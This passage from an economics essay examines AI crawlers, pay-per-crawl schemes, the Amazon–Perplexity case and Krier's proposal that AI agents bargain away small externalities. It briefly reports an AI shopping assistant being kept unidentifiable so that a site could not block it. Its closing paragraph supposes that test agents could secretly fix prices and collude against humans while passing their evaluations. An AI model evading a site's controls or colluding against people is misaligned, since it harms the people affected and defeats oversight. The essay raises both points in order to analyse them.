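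Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would block these three crawlers on any site that had chosen to block training, but later dropped the plan. It replaced the block with a setting that publishes a "no training" request and still lets the three crawlers in for search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). According to Cloudflare's *Say it once*, to qualify, a company must honour the request, let sites opt out of AI summaries and show which pages it made available for training. Microsoft does not expect to support the request until early 2027.

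This resembles a Coasean bargain without money, in which the crawlers keep their access and the sites get a promise about training. A small site could not have obtained that promise alone. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training and very few want to leave search, so Cloudflare could bargain for many owners with similar wishes. But the promise is hard to enforce, because a server's log records that Googlebot fetched a page, not whether Google later used it to train a model.

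### Making every visitor do a calculation

Some sites have stopped trying to tell visitors apart and instead give every visitor's browser a proof-of-work check. The check is a puzzle that the browser can solve only by trial and error, such as finding a number that a standard formula turns into a result starting with several zeros. Each extra binary zero doubles the average number of tries, but the server can check the answer with one calculation. Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025, adds such a check to a website. GNOME and other open-source projects adopted it after crawlers overloaded their servers.

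The check is a market remedy in the sense that visitors must spend computing time on a puzzle to get access. It requires no agreement, and the site doesn't have to identify visitors or know what a page is worth to anyone. But unlike a tax, it raises no revenue, and the puzzle only uses up electricity and time.

The puzzles also burden human visitors more than crawlers. Suppose each puzzle takes one second. A crawler that solves one for each of a million pages uses 278 hours of processor time, which costs about $14 at 5 cents an hour. If a million people each wait one second, they also lose 278 hours, worth about $2,800 at $10 an hour. People with slow phones wait longer. Sites can reduce the waiting by letting a visitor who has solved one puzzle browse freely for a few days, but a crawler can do the same unless the site limits how many pages each solved puzzle covers.

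Such checks probably work more by stopping programs that cannot run the puzzle than by using up the computing time of those that can. Mueller and colleagues noticed that only a fraction of their expensive traffic ran the code in web pages, as an ordinary browser does. A developer can make a crawler run this code, and an agent that uses a real browser already passes the check.

### Putting a price on pages

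Pay-per-crawl schemes are a more conventional market remedy. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes one in which a site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. The server sends the price in its reply, the crawler can accept or decline, and Cloudflare handles the payment. TollBit sells a similar service. These schemes meet several of Coase's conditions: the site holds a clear right, transaction costs are almost zero, and a crawler that does not pay gets no page.

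The site still has to guess what a page is worth to the crawler, so it will lose some worthwhile deals. Conroy adds that a crawl is a crude measure of value, because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it many times and never use it. In July 2026 Cloudflare began converting the scheme to "Pay Per Use". In one experiment, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its results.

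Charging per crawl and charging per use suit different externalities. Each fetch adds to the load on a server, so a charge per crawl is the right way to cover bandwidth. The value of the writing depends on how often someone uses it, so a charge per use suits it better, but the site's owner then has to trust the AI company's count. Wikimedia needs only the charge per crawl, because anyone may already copy its articles for free.

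It does sell heavy users a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. In a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article, a volunteer pointed out that neither Enterprise nor any free bulk download seemed to include the images crawlers wanted most, so even a considerate company had no approved way to get them. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape text that Wikimedia already offers in bulk, because their owners prefer one tool that works on every site. This is a transaction cost on the crawler's side. Making separate arrangements with a million sites can take more effort than scraping them all, even if the pages are free.

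Machine-readable terms could reduce that cost, because a crawler can read them without a negotiation. Cloudflare's version adds a line to robots.txt with entries such as "search=yes, ai-train=no, use=reference", where the last entry permits a crawler to index, quote and link to a page. The Really Simple Licensing standard, which Reddit and several publishers backed in 2025, also lets a site state a price. Publishers who spoke to Digiday welcomed clearer terms but pointed out that nothing makes an AI company follow them.

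A small site has little bargaining power even when the paperwork is free. If crawlers fetch 10,000 of its pages a month at a tenth of a cent each, it earns $10, less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time. An AI company can do without almost any single site, and it may not need the site's permission, because it can buy the page from a scraping company. TollBit (2026) lists such companies and notes that many do not follow robots.txt by default.

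Cloudflare can give small sites more bargaining power by acting for many of them at once. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth". The same power could also push prices above the cost of the harm that crawling does. Cloudflare both decides which bots count as trustworthy and sells the controls. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not suit small senders for whom being identifiable is too great a burden.

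### Amazon and Perplexity in court

When an agent looks like an ordinary customer, a site may have no way to refuse or charge it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an assistant in its Comet browser that shops for users. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts.

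The legal question was whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as its users'. In March 2026 a district court held that Perplexity probably broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, because Amazon had not authorised its access. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the users' consent did not change that conclusion. The court ordered Perplexity to stop, which gave Amazon the protection of a property rule.

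On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. This moved the entitlement towards users and their agents but did not settle it permanently. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them, and the case returned to the lower court. The reasoning also depends on a user directing the assistant, so it seems to give little support to a crawler that collects pages on its owner's schedule.

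Some of Amazon's losses are real costs, while others may be gains to shoppers. Amazon argued that it has to filter out visits by AI before it bills advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, and that filtering is a real cost. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). If shoppers with agents buy fewer things they don't want, part of Amazon's lost profit is money those shoppers keep.

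Two large companies with lawyers could easily have met to agree on a label, a fee or a limit on visits. They did not, probably in part because neither knew who held the right and each stood to gain from a precedent covering every later agent. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) notes that the operators of small open-source sites cannot realistically go to court.

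## The argument that AI agents will make bargaining cheap

Amazon and Perplexity could afford to fight over who held a right, but most externalities are too small to be worth a phone call. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could settle these small disputes by bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail, for example that they will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The agents negotiate all day and make deals that people would never bother to make themselves.

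In his main example, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent quotes a high price for letting a diesel truck into the street. The truck's agent compares the price with the cost of another route, then either pays a "clean air fee" to the family and the neighbours or sends the truck the other way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero. The fee allows trips that are worth more than the harm they do, whereas a ban would stop them.

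ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, retells the example with £0.02 of pollution. Suppose the passing truck does that much harm to each of 50 households, and a detour would cost the delivery company £3. Letting the truck through does £1 of harm and saves £3, so a deal would create a total gain of £2. If each household spent one minute on the deal, at £12 an hour, their time would cost £10 and nobody would bother. If agents could negotiate for a tenth of a penny per household, the total cost would be 5p.

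In the example, the residents have the right to clean air. If the truck had the right to pass, the residents would have to pay for it to take another route, and each household would prefer that the others pay.

### Which costs agents could cut

| Transaction cost | In the truck example | What agents could save |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding every household the truck affects | Most of it, if every household has an agent that others can find |
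| Negotiation | Agreeing on a fee | Nearly all the time, but none of the incentive to bluff |
| Monitoring | Checking the truck's route and emissions | Little, unless someone installs trustworthy sensors |
| Enforcement | Making the company pay | Most of it for small sums in escrow, much less for large or disputed harms |

Krier expects negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. A drop that large seems plausible for the cost of searching and of the time people spend haggling. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They point out that an agent uses computing power instead of a person's time, so it can start negotiating months earlier and talk to many sellers at once.

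Agents also add work to bargaining, because somebody has to tell them what their principals want. Shahidi and colleagues note that this is fairly easy for someone selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, and much harder for a buyer, who may care about dozens of things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents interviewed employees for less than ten minutes each before trading their belongings, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

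### The bargaining club

Krier also considers a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner's consent. To stop an owner from holding out for an absurd sum, he proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept. Software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every member receives the same price. Krier argues that members will be honest because overstating their minimum could make the deal fail but would not increase their payment.

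This holds only for members whose figures don't affect the price. Suppose the building would cost three owners $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. If the common price has to satisfy all of them, it is $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total. A developer who would gain $150,000 would refuse, even though the owners' losses total only $90,000. The third owner can also raise the price by claiming $70,000. If the club instead asks for the sum of the three figures and divides it equally, each owner gets $30,000. That leaves the third owner $30,000 worse off, and any owner who adds $3,000 to their figure receives $1,000 more.

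The club could remove any reason to lie by fixing the price in advance, say at $30,000 each, and asking every owner to accept or refuse. But the third owner would refuse, and the club would have to give up a worthwhile project or override the refusal. So Krier's club still faces the conflict that Myerson and Satterthwaite found between honest reports, voluntary participation and efficient deals.

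Even if everyone knows the owners' losses, a club can misuse its power as the only seller. Suppose ten owners would each lose $10,000, and the developer's gain, which only the developer knows, is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $400,000. Each party that can refuse consent names a price, and the project goes ahead if the developer can pay the total. With *k* such parties, each does best by adding $300,000/(*k* + 1) to its actual loss.

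| Who names a price | Total price | Chance of a deal | Average gain per owner | Share of best joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten owners separately | $373,000 | 7% | $1,900 | 17% |
| A club of nine and one outsider | $300,000 | 25% | $2,800 in the club, $25,000 outside | 56% |
| A club of all ten | $250,000 | 37.5% | $5,600 | 75% |
| A price equal to the actual losses | $100,000 | 75% | 0 | 100% |

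The club is an improvement on ten separate vetoes. But a member of the full club can raise their average gain from $5,600 to $25,000 by leaving, so a voluntary club may not last. Krier imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition against a factory "in a nanosecond", but they could leave it just as quickly. A compulsory club would hold together, but it would be a small local government.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines a similar idea, in which every worker has an agent that bargains with employers over automation. It finds that a deal between one firm and its own workers does not account for the business other firms lose when laid-off workers spend less. The firms cannot easily make a deal among themselves either, because each does better by automating, no matter what the others do, and free negotiation does not change that incentive.

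### A charge on the price an owner names

For owners who keep naming absurd prices, Krier suggests a fee based on a tax idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. An owner would regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim. Few people would exaggerate for long, because at 1% a year, claiming that a $500,000 house is worth $10 million would raise the fee from $5,000 to $100,000 a year.

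The fee does much less about ordinary exaggeration. Suppose a building next door would cost an owner $20,000. Each year there is a 10% chance that a developer turns up, whose gain is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100,000. The owner names a price in advance and must consent if the developer pays it. With the price *p* in thousands of dollars and a yearly fee at rate *t*, the owner's average result for the year is

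0.1 × (1 − *p*/100) × (*p* − 20) − *tp*

This is largest when *p* = 60 − 500*t*.

| Yearly fee | Price the owner names | Owner pays each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60,000 | 0 |
| 1% | $55,000 | $550 |
| 4% | $40,000 | $1,600 |
| 8% | $20,000 | $1,600 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The owner will state their true loss only if the fee is 8%, which is the chance in any one year that a developer appears who would pay that amount. To set the fee, an authority has to know how often developers come and what they would pay, but Krier argues for bargaining on the grounds that planners lack this sort of local knowledge. If the fee is too high, the owner understates the loss and may have to accept less than the true amount.

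The fee also makes participation involuntary. An honest owner pays $1,600 a year and, when a developer comes, receives just enough to cover the loss. An untaxed veto would be worth more to the owner. An owner who would suffer a severe loss but has little cash might have to name a low price to afford the fee.

Krier's other safeguard would make owners who veto a project compensate the people who would have benefited, such as future tenants. That would give the public part of a right that belonged to the owners. It might be a good idea, but someone would have to estimate the tenants' losses, which the tenants have their own reasons to exaggerate.

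### What Krier leaves to the state

Krier accepts that agents cannot decide who starts with which right. He calls this a constitutional choice, and would start from existing law and change it democratically. He also accepts that wealth affects what people will sell. Suppose 50 households on a rich street each ask 10p to let the truck pass, while 50 on a poor street each ask 2p. The truck takes the poor street because that costs £1 instead of £5, although its fumes do the same damage to people's lungs on either street. Krier would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of money, but somebody would have to decide which questions to settle that way.

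Courts would still have to act if the delivery company refused to pay its fee. Krier acknowledges Acemoglu's point that nobody can hold the state itself to a bargain, and hopes public records of prices will make broken promises politically damaging.

Krier wants the state to prohibit actions with catastrophic risks outright, rather than leave them to bargaining. A person who plans to release a pathogen is not going to bargain with the victims, and no payment could make up for the deaths.

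### Cheap messages use up attention

Shahidi and colleagues are less sure than Krier that lower transaction costs will make markets work better. One worry is price obfuscation. If a shopper's agent can compare every offer, sellers have a reason to make offers harder to compare, for example with fees that depend on the date or discounts that depend on the customer. Economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easier, but it largely failed to. Some transaction costs exist because people profit from them, and those people will try to restore the ones that agents remove.

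They also worry about congestion of people's attention, because an agent that can send offers for almost nothing will send a great many.

Suppose a job is worth $5,000 more to each applicant than their next best option. All the applicants are equally good, so the employer picks one at random. With *N* applicants, an application is worth $5,000/*N* on average. If applying takes $20 worth of effort, people keep applying until there are 250 applicants. If AI cuts that cost to $1, they keep applying until there are 5,000. The applicants spend a total of $5,000 in both cases, so cheaper applications save them nothing as a group, and the employer has 20 times as many to read. Real applicants differ, and a larger pool may contain a better one, but each applicant still ignores the employer's reading time and the reduction in other applicants' chances.

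Hiring in 2026 looks somewhat like this. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, compares current application numbers with those before the pandemic. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that hiring takes longer even though applying is quicker. These trends have other possible causes, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

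Employers can lower the cost of reading each application by using agents. But *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports that reading every message becomes burdensome for agents too, and that unread requests can hold up coordination across a whole network.

Economists studied this problem when spam was the main concern. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, argued that a higher cost of sending shifts the work of screening from receivers to senders, who already know what their messages contain. Anderson and de Palma (2009), in *Information congestion*, found that recipients may read more messages when sending costs more, because the average message is then more useful. Loder et al. (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, applied the Coase theorem by giving recipients property rights in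 their attention. These results suggest that the best cost of sending a message is above zero, whereas Krier's essay treats transaction costs mainly as obstacles.

### Effort as a signal

The effort behind a message can also be evidence about its sender. A worker who suits a job usually finds it easier to write a good, specific application, so a tailored letter is evidence of ability. That stops being true if anyone can produce the same letter with one click.

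In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers for short projects. Before language models were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. Both patterns weakened sharply or vanished once AI could write proposals.

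They then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The joint surplus fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing and the less able ones tended to work for less.

The actual effect on the platform was milder still. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened after the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation with a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or wages over the following months. Employers had found a substitute signal in reputation scores, which newcomers lack. In a podcast interview, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill says that under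 some conditions AI can even make differences in skill easier to see.

Platforms can again give people a reason to be selective about the messages they send. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites may charge for each post. A fee favours people with money, but a quota can make people selective without charging them. Freelancer.com allowed free members 6 bids a month, so they had to save them for the jobs they wanted most. Members who paid $8.95 got 100 bids and the AI writing tool.

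In Krier's street example, a binding offer to pay is still a good signal that the sender cares about the outcome, because the sender loses money if the other side accepts, but a demand for compensation is not. A resident who spends an evening at a planning meeting shows that they care about the building, whereas an agent can object to every building in town without any effort from the person it represents.

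### Better and worse agents

Bargaining through AI agents may also favour whoever has the better agent. Anthropic tested this in December 2025 with 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. In the version of the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two parallel versions, Anthropic secretly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5.

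For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People did not seem to notice the difference. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one version of the trial and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This was a small trial among colleagues, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users with weaker agents lost significant sums to stronger ones.

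The evidence is mixed on whether an agent's instructions affect the results of bargaining. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for their agents, and the results varied more than when humans bargained with each other. A skilled negotiator may therefore keep an advantage even when everyone has the same model.

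Competing to have the better agent can also waste money. Suppose an upgrade costs $1 per deal and improves the price by $2.50 for the side that buys it. If both sides buy it, the price presumably returns to about where it was, and each side is $1 poorer. Better agents may also find extra deals, as Opus did, so the spending is not necessarily all waste.

Krier compares agents to phones, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He proposes that governments either provide a basic agent, as they provide public defenders, or give people vouchers for an agent. The comparison holds if agents soon become good enough that improvements stop mattering. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. A basic agent would then do well enough in a parking dispute but badly against a developer. *The Agentic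 Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another remedy, certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. That would protect weaker agents but rule out some useful deals.

### Britain's programme on trust between agents

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, is spending nearly £50 million on tools that would let agents negotiate, check and enforce agreements without relying on a shared platform. Its plan cites Krier as well as Shahidi and colleagues. ARIA leaves industry to make agents capable and loyal, and focuses on how agents that do not trust each other can make deals.

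Much of the work concerns monitoring and enforcement, where the truck example is weakest. One research track is about how an agent can tell that a sensor reading is authentic, which residents would need to know before charging a truck for its fumes. Another aim is "verifiable forgetting", which would let a lender examine someone's financial history and then prove that it had deleted the data. This could make people more willing to reveal private information when negotiating, though they could still choose what to reveal.

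ARIA plans to open a physical test site, the Arena, in early 2027. Agents there will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products, while rival teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA plans to score agents on whether they complete their tasks and follow their security rules, such as not leaking data. Two agents that secretly fixed prices could score well on both. ARIA lists collusion against humans and unequal access among its concerns, but the Arena's tests will reveal these harms only if its designers also measure how the agents' deals harm everyone else.
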